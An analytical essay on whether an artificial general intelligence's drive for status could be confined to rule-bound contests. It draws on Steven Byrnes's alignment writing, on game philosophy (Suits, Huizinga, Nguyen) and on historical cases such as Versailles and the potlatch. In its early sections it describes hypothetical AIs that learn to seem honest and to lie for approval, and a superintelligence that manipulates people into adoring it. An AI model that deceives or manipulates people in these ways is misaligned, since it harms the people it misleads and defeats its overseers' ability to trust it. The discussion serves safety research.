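# Confining an AGI's drive for status to contests with agreed rules

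## What is a status drive, and what would it mean to confine it?

A status drive is a motive to gain or keep standing in the eyes of others for its own sake, and not only for the benefits it brings. People have such a motive, or at least behave as though they do. Sport, literary prizes, elections and the race to be first with a scientific discovery all let them compete for rank under rules they accept beforehand. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to learn and do most things a capable human can. If an AGI one day had a status drive, engineers might try to confine it by designing the system to seek rank only in contests like these, or only through achievements it shared with others.

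Whether the idea is sound depends on how an AGI would acquire any drive, and on where the human drive for status comes from.

### How a brain-like AGI would come to want things

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical machine that would learn by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, takes that algorithm to be a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. "Model-based" means that it also learns to predict the world, so it can predict the results of an action before trying it. "Actor-critic" means that one part of the system proposes actions and another part, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out. The scores correct the critic's estimates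 over time.

The scores come from the reward function, which is code that programmers write. They can put whatever they like in it, and Byrnes thinks this choice is by far the most important way to influence what a brain-like AGI ends up wanting. The human counterpart, he says, is a set of dozens of innate drives, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good."

A system can also come to want things that its reward function doesn't specify. In an earlier essay, *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes points out that people avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, while they avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate reaction. Only the fear of spiders comes from the reward function. An AGI could likewise acquire a status drive that no programmer wrote, if its existing rewards made status attractive.

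Today's chatbots get whatever motives they have in a different way. A large language model learns largely by imitating text that people wrote, so it picks up human habits of conduct, including some that in people come from caring what others think. Researchers disagree about whether those habits are solid or will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side in his 2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, because he does not expect language models to reach AGI, though much of the industry is betting that they will. He contrasts them with reinforcement-learning agents, which would have human-like social motives only if programmers wrote something into the reward function that produced them. He says that nobody yet knows how to do this.

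A desire for influence is related to the status drive, but it would probably arise in an AGI without being built in. Byrnes observes in *Social status part 2/2* that a person who gets to lead also gets to satisfy all her other wishes, such as picking the restaurant and the topic of conversation. Everyone therefore has some reason to want influence, whatever else they want. An AGI with no interest in admiration could still cultivate a good reputation because it is useful, and confining a status drive would not prevent this.

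### What people seek when they seek status

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because she seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. The paper distinguishes status from power, which rests on control over resources or the ability to punish. A supervisor who got his job through nepotism may have power but no status. Status also differs from belonging, since people can be fond of a friend without looking up to him.

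Two features of this definition matter for confinement. Status depends on the setting. Athletic ability earns it in a sports team but not among engineers, and the same woman can rank high at work and low in her family. That gives some reason to think a motive for rank could apply in one setting and not another. But status also depends on how useful a person *seems*, so someone who projects great confidence can gain it while being bad at the job.

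The definition leaves out rank that people yield out of fear, which researchers call dominance. They call freely granted rank prestige. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich trace dominance to aggression, threats and intimidation, and prestige to competence or the ability to produce benefits for others. An employee who gives way to a colleague for fear of offending her is responding to dominance. A teenage fan who meets a pop singer and wants to go to whatever bar the singer suggests is responding to prestige, even if she will never see the singer again. Byrnes uses both kinds of case but treats them as caricatures that don't divide social life cleanly. Flattering the boss to get a favour, for example, fits neither. Status in the broad sense, meaning standing that brings deference or esteem, covers both dominance and prestige.

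Anderson and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental motive, meaning that people want status for its own sake. They found that it meets their four conditions for such a motive: satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives a wide range of behaviour, it is not a by-product of some other motive, and it appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

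Some fairly strong evidence links status to well-being. Across studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, one standard deviation more status went with almost half a standard deviation more well-being on average (a standardised coefficient of .45). Self-reported status still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for how accepted and liked people felt. After business students graduated, those who had higher status among their co-workers than they'd had among their classmates became happier, and those who had lower status became less happy. A survey by Tay and Diener of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected was linked to well-being in every region it examined, independently of belonging.

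Some experimental evidence supports this as well. Researchers asked people to imagine dealing with someone who was respected either a great deal or very little, to shift how much status the participants felt they had. Those who felt higher in status reported greater well-being, with no change in how accepted they felt.

I would put less weight on this than the word "fundamental" invites.

The students rated their own status, so a good or bad mood could have affected both measures, and the experiment relied on an imagined encounter. Controlling for belonging also rules out only one rival explanation. People may have learned to like status because it brings influence and better access to scarce resources. Anderson and colleagues remark that modern social life would probably produce a broad desire for status even if evolution had not. So the evidence supports a strong and widespread motive that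 is more than a wish for company. Someone writing a reward function most needs to know whether that motive is innate or learned, and the evidence leaves this open.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes proposes that the drive for status grows out of something simpler, a component of the human reward function that makes us feel good when people we like or admire think well of us, and bad when they think poorly of us. He calls this component Approval Reward.

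Byrnes's example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* is a conversation in which a woman called Zoe and her companion have each other's attention. The companion feels good when Zoe seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The reward then spreads to similar situations, so that even when Zoe is absent, imagining what she would think gives him a fainter version of the same feeling. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day in most people, and that it explains why they take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

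This reward is unusual because it responds to what a person is thinking about as well as to what happens. Byrnes contrasts it with the reward given to a robot whose owner secretly presses a button whenever the robot follows a rule. He argues that the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following rules, rather than take pride in following them, and that it would have no objection to deceiving the owner.

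All of this is conjecture about the brain. Byrnes locates the mechanism in a few hypothetical cell groups in the hypothalamus, and he says the details remain unsettled even for humans.

### Is status itself the goal?

If Approval Reward is roughly right, evolution did not need to produce a specific desire for status. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes objects to explaining behaviour by positing an innate drive to lead or to be dominant, because he thinks such drives are "at the wrong level" to be plausible as neuroscience. A genome can build in a reflex to look at faces, but it is much harder to see how it could specify an abstraction like rank, which a child has to learn and which looks different in every culture. The essay proposed two simpler drives, one to feel liked or admired and one to feel feared. Byrnes now treats the drive to feel liked as part of Approval Reward, and he still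 thinks the drive to feel feared has a separate circuit.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* takes the opposite view, that evolution did make an abstract concept into a long-term goal, and relied on each person's intelligence to work out what counts as status locally. It argues that the markers of status vary enormously and keep changing. People pursue prestige even on internet forums, where they never see one another's faces, so they cannot simply be chasing a fixed set of physical cues. The paper names Byrnes as a likely objector.

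Byrnes replies that the reward starts in face-to-face encounters and generalises to similar situations, including online ones. A boy may want to sit at the popular table at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner. An observer would call both wishes status-seeking, but the boy may have no single idea that connects them, only two things that each feel good to imagine.

The forum example fits either account, but the difference matters a lot to an engineer. If an AGI had one internal concept of status with its planning attached, someone might find that concept and restrict it. If status-seeking is a family of separate wishes that arise wherever approval is available, there is no one thing to restrict, and new wishes could appear in settings the designers never considered.

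Approval also doesn't reliably teach good conduct. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers an AGI that wants the approval of a particular man, Hugh. Only some of the occasions when Hugh approves will involve honesty, but all of them will involve Hugh expressing approval, so the AGI is likely to learn to come across in ways he likes. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how things seem. Byrnes expects the result to be a conventional status drive, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval".

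Byrnes prefers a different route to pride, one that starts from something the agent already enjoys. For example, a man who loves the taste of wine comes to admire other people who love wine, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AGI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to take pride in being truthful. Byrnes says his understanding of the details is hazy, and nobody has built such a system.

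### Why anyone would fence the drive in

The obvious option is to leave status-seeking out of an AGI, and Byrnes lists it with teenage angst and bloodlust among the human traits that designers probably should not copy. He illustrates the danger in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that a superintelligence that wanted human admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The optimist does not dispute that a pure desire for prestige leads there, but argues that Approval Reward also produces a pride in one's own virtues that does not aim at any outcome in the world. For example, people can care how they would look to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash it.

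That pride is the reason not to delete the whole mechanism. Byrnes thinks an AGI that pursued a goal with no regard for norms would be dangerous under almost any goal, even a kind one. An AGI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure, for example, might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. He wants honesty and sincere helpfulness mixed in, and the only way he sees to get them is through pride in one's self-image. In humans, both that pride and status-seeking grow out of Approval Reward, so an AGI with the pride may also want prestige. The drive to feel feared is easier to remove, because he sees no use for it in an AGI.

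Confinement is a response to that predicament. Designers would not need contests if they could get the pride without the prestige-seeking, which is roughly what Byrnes's own preferred approach attempts. If they could not, they might leave the drive in place and give it a harmless outlet. One objection is that anyone able to confine a motive so precisely should also be able to remove it. The best reply is that removing it might also remove the conscience, but a motive so entangled with ordinary good behaviour will also be hard to confine.

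Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for confining an AGI's status drive to contests with agreed rules. The science fiction writer David Brin has argued for a related idea, regulated rivalry among AIs, but he focuses on how AIs might check one another. Byrnes covers the drives in detail and advises against copying the one for status.

### Two versions of the design

In the version built on contained contests, the AGI wants to finish ahead of others at something like chess, forecasting or proving theorems, so one entrant can rise only if another falls. In the version built on cooperative achievement, the AGI gains standing by contributing to work that others value. Humans do grant status this way. In laboratory games described by Anderson and colleagues, players who gave more to a common fund earned more respect from the group, though players also gave more when others could see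 them. Several contributors can rise together in the esteem of outsiders, but if the AGI cares about being the *most* admired, it is competing with the other contributors again.

Both versions need a boundary, and "a contest with rules" describes it too loosely. In this report, a bounded arena is a contest whose rules settle five things.

| Element | What the rules settle | In a chess tournament |
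|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Who competes, with no additions midway | The players on the entry list |
| Means | What an entrant may do to win | Moves on the board, without computer help or bribes |
| Judge | Who decides the result, beyond the entrants' control | The rules of the game and an arbiter |
| Prize | What the winner receives | A title and a place in the rankings |
| Limits | When the contest ends, and that its result decides nothing else | The final round; the champion gains no authority over the losers |

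Some familiar contests meet this standard better than others. A chess club comes close. An election has a list of candidates, campaign rules and a count, but it fails on limits by design, because the winner governs. Cooperative achievement does poorly on nearly every row. Useful work has no natural end, and it is judged by whoever benefits, who may be the people an AGI could most easily flatter.

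An entrant leaves the arena when it seeks rank by means or in places that the rules exclude. A player who bribes the arbiter has left the arena, and so has a player who wins honestly and then uses his fame to run the club. Spillover is a separate problem, in which competing or watching changes how someone behaves elsewhere even though nobody has broken a rule.

Human institutions mostly confine conduct rather than desire. Tournament rules govern how a chess master plays, but they don't stop him from wanting people to admire him at dinner. Someone writing a reward function could try to confine the desire itself, by building an AGI that cares about its tournament ranking and is indifferent to praise everywhere else. But if Byrnes is right about where pride comes from, an AGI whose Approval Reward worked only inside the contest would take no pride in being honest outside it. The designers would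 have to remove the desire for rank outside the contest while keeping the desire to deserve approval, and on his account both desires come from the same reward in humans.

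## What makes a contest separate from ordinary life?

A chess player may leave her opponent's pieces alone because an arbiter is watching, or because she wants to play chess and moving them would not be chess. Either motive produces the same conduct until the arbiter leaves the room. Philosophers of games have mostly written about the player who would still follow the rules then, and about what exactly she has accepted.

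### Ground marked off beforehand

Much of the writing on what separates a contest from ordinary life goes back to Huizinga's *Homo Ludens* (1949), a historian's study of play as a foundation of culture. Huizinga gives play three main characteristics. First, it is voluntary, and someone who plays under orders is only imitating play. Second, it stands outside "ordinary" life, and the players know this. For example, a four-year-old playing trains on a row of chairs told his father not to kiss the engine, or the carriages wouldn't think it was real. Third, play has limits of time and place. In a passage reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Johan Huizinga on finding order in the playground*, Huizinga groups the arena, the card table, the "magic circle", the tennis court and the court of justice as "temporary worlds within the ordinary world". Later writers use "magic circle" for the boundary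 between play and ordinary life.

Taken strictly, Huizinga's account of play covers few of the contests that people fight hardest over. His summary, quoted in David Labaree's *Johan Huizinga on the Centrality of Play* (2021), rules out material interest and profit, so a professional footballer would not be playing, and neither would a candidate for office. Huizinga also thought the boundary between play and seriousness was weak. He calls the contrast "always fluid" and says that players can get carried away by a game at any time.

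Huizinga was unimpressed by the idea of play as an outlet. He lists several theories of his day in which play discharges surplus energy, releases harmful impulses or satisfies a desire to dominate. Confining a status drive to contests relies on a similar idea. Huizinga objects that such theories assume play must serve something else, and so never explain why it is fun. He argues that nature could have provided the same release through mechanical exercises. His objection matters in practice because someone who enjoys a contest for itself has a reason to stay in it even when release is available elsewhere.

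A fight can stay within limits without a rulebook. Huizinga's first example is young dogs, which invite one another to play with a ceremonious posture, pretend to be furious, and do not bite hard on a playmate's ear. The invitation marks the scuffle as play. By biting softly, a dog handicaps itself, since a hard bite would presumably settle the fight faster. This everyday observation doesn't show whether a dog understands that it is following a rule, but it suggests that restraint in a fight can come from something much simpler than a considered acceptance of rules, even with no referee present.

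### Suits's definition of a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits wanted a definition that would fit every game and nothing else. He worked it out in *What Is a Game?* (1967), explained its parts in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), and built his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) around it. In its short version, he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." The full version has four parts: a goal, permitted means, rules and an attitude.

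A runner in a footrace may want to take part, to win, and to cross the finish line first. These are different aims, because she could cross the line first by cutting across the infield, without winning. Suits calls crossing the line first the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. Anyone can describe a pre-lusory goal without mentioning the game, whereas winning makes sense only within it. In golf the pre-lusory goal is a ball in a hole, and in boxing it is an opponent on the floor for a count of ten.

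The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the pre-lusory goal. A boxer may not put his opponent on the floor by shooting him, and a golfer may not drop the ball into the hole by hand. Suits uses the term "lusory means" for the methods the rules still allow, such as swinging a club. He calls the rules constitutive because someone who breaks one has stopped playing, whereas someone who takes her eye off the ball is still playing, only badly. He makes an exception for rules with a fixed penalty, as in hockey, where a player may sensibly commit the foul and accept the punishment.

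Players accept rules against efficient methods so that the contest can take place. Suits calls this the lusory attitude. People often rule out efficient methods for ordinary reasons, such as danger, and a runner would avoid cutting across the infield if it were full of land mines. In a race, she stays off the infield only because a rule forbids crossing it, and she accepts the rule so that there can be a race.

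He illustrates it with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C for a concert, and he is annoyed to learn of a rule against going through B, the quickest way. He asks Jones, who is making the same trip, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he wants to reach C without going through B, and before Robinson does. He has no particular interest in being at C. Smith obeys the rule under protest, but Jones could not do what he set out to do without it.

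Many activities have strict rules but are not games in this sense. Suits imagines a man who tries to save a colleague from a murderer without killing the murderer. He limits his means, as a golfer does, but he does so because he thinks killing is wrong. A politician who tries to get elected without lying also has a reason from outside the activity. The same seems true of science, where researchers have a rule against inventing data because invented data are worthless, not to make discovery more of a challenge. Elections and scientific races can therefore produce winners, but a rival who cares only about winning lacks a game player's reason to respect their rules.

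Suits allows that someone can play a game in order to be admired. He sets aside the hope of winning a cash prize or showing off to an audience as a private motive that some players happen to have. A runner can enter a race for glory and still be running a race. The test is whether she would accept glory without winning. Suits says that a poker player who cheats to get the pot has replaced the aim of winning with that of gaining money, and a runner who cheats for applause has made the same kind of exchange.

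The lusory attitude also doesn't make a player safe to be near. In another of Suits's examples, a child crawls onto a motor-racing track. One driver can avoid her only by leaving the track, which would disqualify him, so he runs her over and finishes the race. Suits argues that the driver was still playing the game because he broke no constitutive rule, and that he would have stopped playing only if he had done something like cut across the infield. Suits's definition limits how a player may pursue the pre-lusory goal, but not what he may do to go on playing. Getting an AGI to respect the rules of a contest is therefore not enough to make it safe, because it could follow every rule and still do great harm to people outside the game, unless the rules protect them.

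### Cheats, triflers and spoilsports

In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Suits sorts people at a game by whether they accept its goal and its rules. Players accept both. A trifler accepts the rules but not the goal, like someone who makes only legal chess moves but is trying to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. A cheat accepts the goal but not the rules. A spoilsport accepts neither, and may tip over the board. Unlike spoilsports, triflers and cheats still recognise what Suits calls the institution of the game, which Mitchell takes to include the track, the players and the spectators.

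Huizinga thought the spoilsport did more damage than the cheat. The University of Tulsa's *On Being a Poor Sport* suggests this may be because the cheat respects the rules enough to pretend to follow them. The ranking makes sense for the other players, who lose their game when someone spoils it. But the cheat is probably the harder problem for someone trying to keep a rival inside a contest, because a competent cheat looks just like an honest player, while everyone can see when a spoilsport breaks up the game.

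In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from *The Grasshopper*, Suits shows where cheating leads through a story about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul. They take up sport but find its restrictions absurd, and see no reason to call a tennis ball honestly when the opponent can't see where it landed. They break every rule they can without being caught or punished. They add radar-controlled balls to golf, and Abdul hires two men to raise and lower the tennis net at convenient moments. In their last chess match, Ivan makes an illegal move with his queen, so Abdul puts the queen in his pocket. Ivan then glues Abdul's king to the board, Abdul produces a bottle of solvent, and they fight all night.

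In Mitchell's account, the generals decide that a past victory is worthless unless it leads to future domination, and that the only contest left for them is a fight to the finish. They agree to begin at a set time the next morning, then realize that this agreement is another rule.

This farcical story shows a problem with relying on enforcement alone. Ivan and Abdul obey a rule only when they have to, so each game turns into a struggle over who can make the other obey. Their view of victory is also incompatible with a bounded contest, whose result is supposed to settle nothing outside it.

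### Can a cheat win?

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits argues that cheats cannot win, because a person can't win a game without playing it and can't play it without obeying its rules. Someone who lies about his golf score may go home with the trophy, but he has not won at golf. If this is right, an agent that truly wanted to win would gain nothing by cheating.

Sport poses a difficulty for the idea that a contest exists only while its players follow the rules. MacRae, in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports* (2023), quotes an argument Craig Lehman made in 1981. Many fans believed that the baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry threw an illegal pitch, the spitball. Even if they were right, nobody would conclude that Perry had never won a game, or that no baseball took place when he pitched.

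MacRae agrees with Lehman's conclusion but not with his reasoning. Lehman held that a player who breaks only a few rules is still playing. MacRae points out that Suits can easily answer that a bank robber is still a robber even if most of what he did in the bank was legal.

MacRae bases his own explanation on two ways of prohibiting something. An illegal knight move in chess is void, like an invalid will, and does not count as a move. A hockey player who holds back a faster opponent has committed a foul, and because hockey has penalties for fouls, the foul is part of the game even if the referee misses it. Cheats therefore do sometimes win, and how often depends on detection. Sprinting officials have technology that catches false starts, but football referees can't always spot a dive. MacRae thinks "cheaters never win" is true only in an honorific sense of winning.

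MacRae's argument is the more convincing one for team sports, which he mainly discusses, but he may concede too much about chess. A player can secretly receive a computer's suggestions while making only legal moves. None of those moves is void, and her win will stand unless an arbiter finds out.

Suits's claim holds up only as a point about motive. Cheating is pointless for someone who wants to have beaten her opponents at the game. But anyone with a status drive would want others to think she beat them, and cheating can achieve that because other people see the trophy and may never learn how she got it.

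### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play from striving play. An achievement player wants to win for its own sake or for what winning brings. A striving player adopts the goal of winning because she wants the struggle, which she can't have without trying to win. Friends may try their hardest to beat each other at a board game all evening and not care an hour later who won.

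In *The Score* (January 2026), Nguyen makes a related distinction between an activity's goal and its purpose. His example, quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), is fly-fishing. Catching fish, he writes, is "the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing." Because he is trying to catch fish, he knows where to look on the river, and looking leads him to begin noticing the insects, hummingbirds and wild asparagus.

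Striving play, in which a player tries to win for the sake of the struggle, is close to what a designer would want from a confined drive. The desire to win lasts only as long as the game, and cheating would spoil the struggle. But unlike someone with a status drive, a striving player doesn't much care where she ranks once the game is over. Building an AGI that played only for the struggle would therefore mean replacing the status drive with another motive, which might well be the better plan. It is unclear whether a capable AGI would play this way.

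Nguyen warns of value capture, in which a metric meant to measure progress replaces the original goal. In *The Score by C Thi Nguyen review* (2026), Tim Clare describes becoming obsessed with points on the language app Duolingo, until his place on the leaderboard mattered more to him than learning. Value capture also happens to institutions, as in the University of Utah's example of algorithms that predict student success by graduation rate and leave out growth in curiosity and creativity.

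Points are enjoyable in a game but often miserable at work. *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a set of reader's notes on the book, says this is partly because people can't easily opt out of the scoring systems in their lives, where there is no magic circle to contain them. In an interview, Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says he worries that people stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them. Martin's *Book Review* (2026) quotes him on whether people can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

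Whether a contest stays separate from ordinary life depends partly on what outsiders do with the result. A chess rating can have little effect outside chess while only chess players care about it. If employers and newspapers begin to treat it as a measure of intelligence, players have much more to gain from a high rating and more reason to cheat, even though the rules of chess haven't changed.

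## Has moving rivalry into contests reduced conflict outside them?

People who expect contests to keep the peace usually have one of two mechanisms in mind. Under the replacement hypothesis, rivals who can win rank in a contest will stop fighting for it elsewhere, because the contest is an easier way to get it. Under the discharge hypothesis, which psychologists call catharsis, competing or even watching uses up an aggressive urge that would otherwise do more harm elsewhere. Sceptics suspect that contests spread rivalry instead. People who practise beating others, or who merely care which side won, may stay hostile afterwards, and this spillover would make life outside the contest more violent.

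If contests replace conflict, violence should fall when a society opens a contest and return when the contest closes. People should be calmer after a match than before it if contests discharge aggression, and more hostile if contests spread rivalry. More than one of these ideas could be true. A country might fight fewer wars because it holds tournaments, yet still see people become more hostile after every final.

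If contests discharge the drive for status, an AGI's drive would weaken each time it competed. If they instead replace conflict as a way to gain status, the drive would stay at full strength, and good behaviour would depend on keeping the contest open and worth winning.

### Warriors into courtiers

The best-known historical case for replacement comes from the German sociologist Norbert Elias, in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) and *The Court Society* (1969). A medieval French lord kept armed followers and fought his neighbours for land, so his rank depended on the force he could raise. Over several centuries the kings of France gained control of taxation and the army, while rising prices reduced the real value of what nobles earned from their estates. By the reign of Louis XIV, many great families needed royal pensions and offices, and they had to attend the king to get them.

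At Versailles, where Louis XIV settled his court in 1682, nobles competed for marks of favour, such as the right to hand the king his shirt in the morning or, for a duchess, to sit on a stool in the queen's presence while women of lower rank stood. A courtier improved his chances by watching his rivals, hiding his feelings and choosing his words, while violence did nothing to help him. Norbert Elias argues that over generations this restraint became second nature.

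Louis inherited much of the ceremony, but he judged it and used it to play families off against one another. As a boy he had lived through the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653 in which great nobles raised troops against the crown. As king he commanded by far the largest army in the country, so a noble who disliked the competition at court could no longer go home and start a war.

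Versailles was not a bounded arena, because winning favour there brought governorships, incomes and military commands outside the palace. Nobles had once fought for these things, so offering them as rewards probably made the contest more effective at drawing nobles in.

Historians have objected to much of this picture. Jeroen Duindam argues in *Myths of Power* that Elias exaggerated the king's power and the nobles' helplessness. Most nobles never lived at court, and Louis depended on noble families to govern the provinces and lead his armies. William Beik's research on Languedoc, in southern France, found that the crown won over the local elite by sharing tax revenue with it and protecting its privileges. If Beik is right, the nobles of Languedoc stopped rebelling because they gained from cooperating with the crown, and court etiquette had little to do with it.

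Nobles also went on fighting. Private war declined in France, but the king's wars grew and filled much of Louis's reign, and nobles served in them as officers. Some went on duelling despite royal edicts.

### Parliament and sport in England

Elias returned to the subject with the British sociologist Eric Dunning in *Quest for Excitement* (1986). In the seventeenth century, English factions fought a civil war, executed one king and drove another abroad. During the eighteenth, the landed families who ran the country came to trust that faction leaders who lost office would keep their estates and their lives. In the same period, gentlemen of this class drew up rules for cricket and horse racing, and took up a form of fox-hunting in which the hounds killed the fox.

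Elias thought the same people were learning one habit in both cricket and politics, which was to fight hard within rules and trust opponents to do the same. He did not claim that cricket had made politics peaceful, or that peaceful politics had produced cricket. So even his own account gives little support to the idea that contests replace other conflict, with people playing cricket instead of rebelling.

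Landowners ran the sports through their clubs and also dominated Parliament; no king set up these contests. Politicians could accept defeat gracefully partly because the state used force against anyone who refused to accept the result. When the Jacobites tried to restore the exiled Stuart dynasty in 1715 and again in 1745, the government defeated them with troops and beheaded several of the lords who had joined them.

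The Dutch sociologist Ruud Stokvis objected that violence was never the central problem in most sports, so a theory about controlling violence can't explain why they acquired rules. Gambling is a simpler explanation for some of the rules. Gentlemen staked large sums on cricket, and in 1727 the Duke of Richmond and a Mr Brodrick put the terms of their matches in writing, presumably to avoid quarrels over who had won.

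### Fighting with property

The Kwakwaka'wakw, whom older writers call the Kwakiutl, live on the coast of British Columbia. At a potlatch, a chief gives away or destroys property in front of guests, who witness his claim to a name or privilege by accepting his gifts. A rival who can't answer with gifts of his own loses face. The American anthropologist Helen Codere argued in her 1950 monograph that this kind of competition had replaced warfare. She took her title from the Kwakwaka'wakw, who spoke of "fighting with property" instead of "with weapons" (the passage is reproduced in a blog post, *Fighting with Property*, 2020), and she took the phrase to describe a real historical change.

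Codere relied heavily on anthropologists' accounts, but Hummel writes in a review of *Fighting with Property* that Codere also used travellers' reports and government records, which she could date. ABC BookWorld, a reference site on British Columbia's authors, summarises her thesis as saying that potlatching replaced warfare within 20 years of European contact. That timing is right only if "contact" means permanent settlement. Her study begins in 1792, when European ships were already visiting, but she dates the potlatch period proper from 1849, when the Hudson's Bay Company built a trading post at Fort Rupert.

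Much else changed after 1849. Trade brought in woollen blankets, which became the main currency of the potlatch and let chiefs give away far more than their grandfathers could have. Epidemics killed so many people that noble positions stood empty, and men who would once have had no claim to them could compete for them. Royal Navy ships also destroyed or shelled Kwakwaka'wakw villages several times between 1850 and 1865. The Kwakwaka'wakw had created the potlatch long before these changes, but colonists supplied much of the wealth for it and most of the force that made raiding dangerous.

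Anthropologists have also questioned how far the potlatch was a contest. An heir normally inherited his position as the firstborn, and everyone knew the order of the lineages long before the ceremony announced it. Angelbeck (2018) argues that discussions of the potlatch often favour reading it as conspicuous consumption or as warfare through gifts, and compares these readings with Indigenous views of the ceremony. Even if chiefs did compete, raiders on this coast had also fought for territory, trade and slaves, which a chief could not get by giving away blankets.

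### The force behind the contests

In all three places, the contest became more attractive while a stronger power was making fighting outside it riskier. French nobles faced a royal army, English rebels faced the government's troops, and Kwakwaka'wakw raiders faced gunboats. Any of these might have reduced fighting without a contest. To separate the effects of the contest and the superior force, a historian would need a society that gained only one of them.

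The potlatch is the closest thing to such a test. Canada outlawed it from 1885 to 1951, and after a large potlatch on Village Island in 1921, the courts sent about twenty people to prison. Codere ends her potlatch period in that year. If the potlatch had been preventing warfare, some warfare should have returned when it was suppressed, but none did. The test is imperfect, because families kept holding potlatches in secret and two generations had passed since the last raids. Still, peace continued after the open contest ended, and the state's power was in place throughout.

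Contests may still have helped by giving rivals another outlet for their ambition, which force alone may not do, and by making submission easier to bear. A prince who could win honour at court perhaps needed less watching than one who had nothing to hope for. But no one in these cases confined powerful rivals by offering them a contest alone. An AGI that its overseers could not overpower would be in the position of a French noble before the king had his army, and none of these cases shows a contest restraining someone in that position.

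### Does competing use up aggression?

Psychologists have tested the discharge hypothesis more directly. According to the political scientist Andrew Bertoli, the most popular view of international sport is that it reduces conflict, partly by giving nationalistic aggression an outlet. The idea owes much to Freud, who thought that unexpressed emotions build up. In the version psychologists call the hydraulic model, anger collects like fluid under pressure until something lets it out.

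Bushman made 600 students angry in an experiment described in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a comment from a fictitious critic, calling it one of the worst the critic had seen. A third of the students then hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic and looking at a photograph of this person. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. Afterwards, all of them could blast the supposed critic with noise in what they thought was a test of reaction speed.

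Students who had thought about their critic while punching were the angriest, and they gave louder and longer blasts than those who had sat still. The difference in aggression was 0.30 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen student who had vented would be more aggressive than a randomly chosen student who had sat still about 58 times in 100. The students who had thought about fitness fell in between, and their aggression did not differ significantly from that of either group. The fitness group had hit the bag more often than the students who thought about their critic, so physical exertion can't explain the pattern.

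This counts against discharge, and it agrees with earlier work that Bushman reviews. In a 1959 experiment, people who hammered nails for ten minutes after being insulted were more hostile to the person who had insulted them than insulted people who did not hammer. But this evidence concerns anger over a recent insult, and a punching bag offers no opponent, no rules and no chance to win. Someone who wants to rank high may not be angry with anyone, so winning a tournament might still satisfy their ambition for a time.

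In a 1973 paper, the American anthropologist Richard Sipes tested whether combative sports drain off aggression by comparing ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones. If sports do this, peaceful societies should have more of them. He found combative sports in nine of the warlike societies and only two of the peaceful ones, a correlation of about 0.7. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three societies would weaken the result considerably. However, Deaner and Smith cite a 1997 study that also contradicts the theory. It found that combative games were more common where homicide was more frequent.

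Sipes's result counts against the replacement idea as well as the discharge idea, since both predict more combative sport where there is less war. It does not show that combative sports cause fighting. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), a review of cross-cultural research, links war to homicide, assault, warlike sports and severe punishments. It suggests that homicide and assault are by-products of war, because parents in warlike societies train their sons to be aggressive. The sports could be part of that training.

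Scalise Sugiyama and colleagues reached a similar view of team play-fighting among hunter-gatherers in 2018. Scalise Sugiyama argues that such games rehearse the skills of lethal raiding, according to *Researchers analyze how competitive team sports shaped the physical and psychological skills* (2018). The University of Oregon's *Early societies used games to prepare them for war, study finds* adds that players can practise these skills in relative safety. She also thinks that games against neighbours let each side judge how formidable the other is. That might sometimes prevent a war by deterring the weaker side, but it could also encourage a strong side to attack.

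### The World Cup and disputes between states

Bertoli compared the foreign policies of countries that only just qualified for the football World Cup with those of countries that only just missed out. A late goal can decide which group a country falls into, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, unlike qualifiers and non-qualifiers in general. Washington Monthly printed the abstract of an early version of his paper, which covers qualification from 1958 to 1998. The groups matched well on a wide range of factors, including past aggression. In the year of the World Cup, the countries that had qualified showed a significant spike in aggression towards other states. Bertoli then repeated the analysis on FIFA's regional championships.

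He attributes the spike to a surge of nationalism. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), which reports the published version, mentions the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras as one of his case studies. The two countries had played each other in World Cup qualifiers shortly before fighting broke out. They were already quarrelling over Salvadoran migrants in Honduras, so football at most inflamed an existing dispute. The war illustrates what a surge of nationalism might do, but his evidence for a general effect is the comparison of near-qualifiers.

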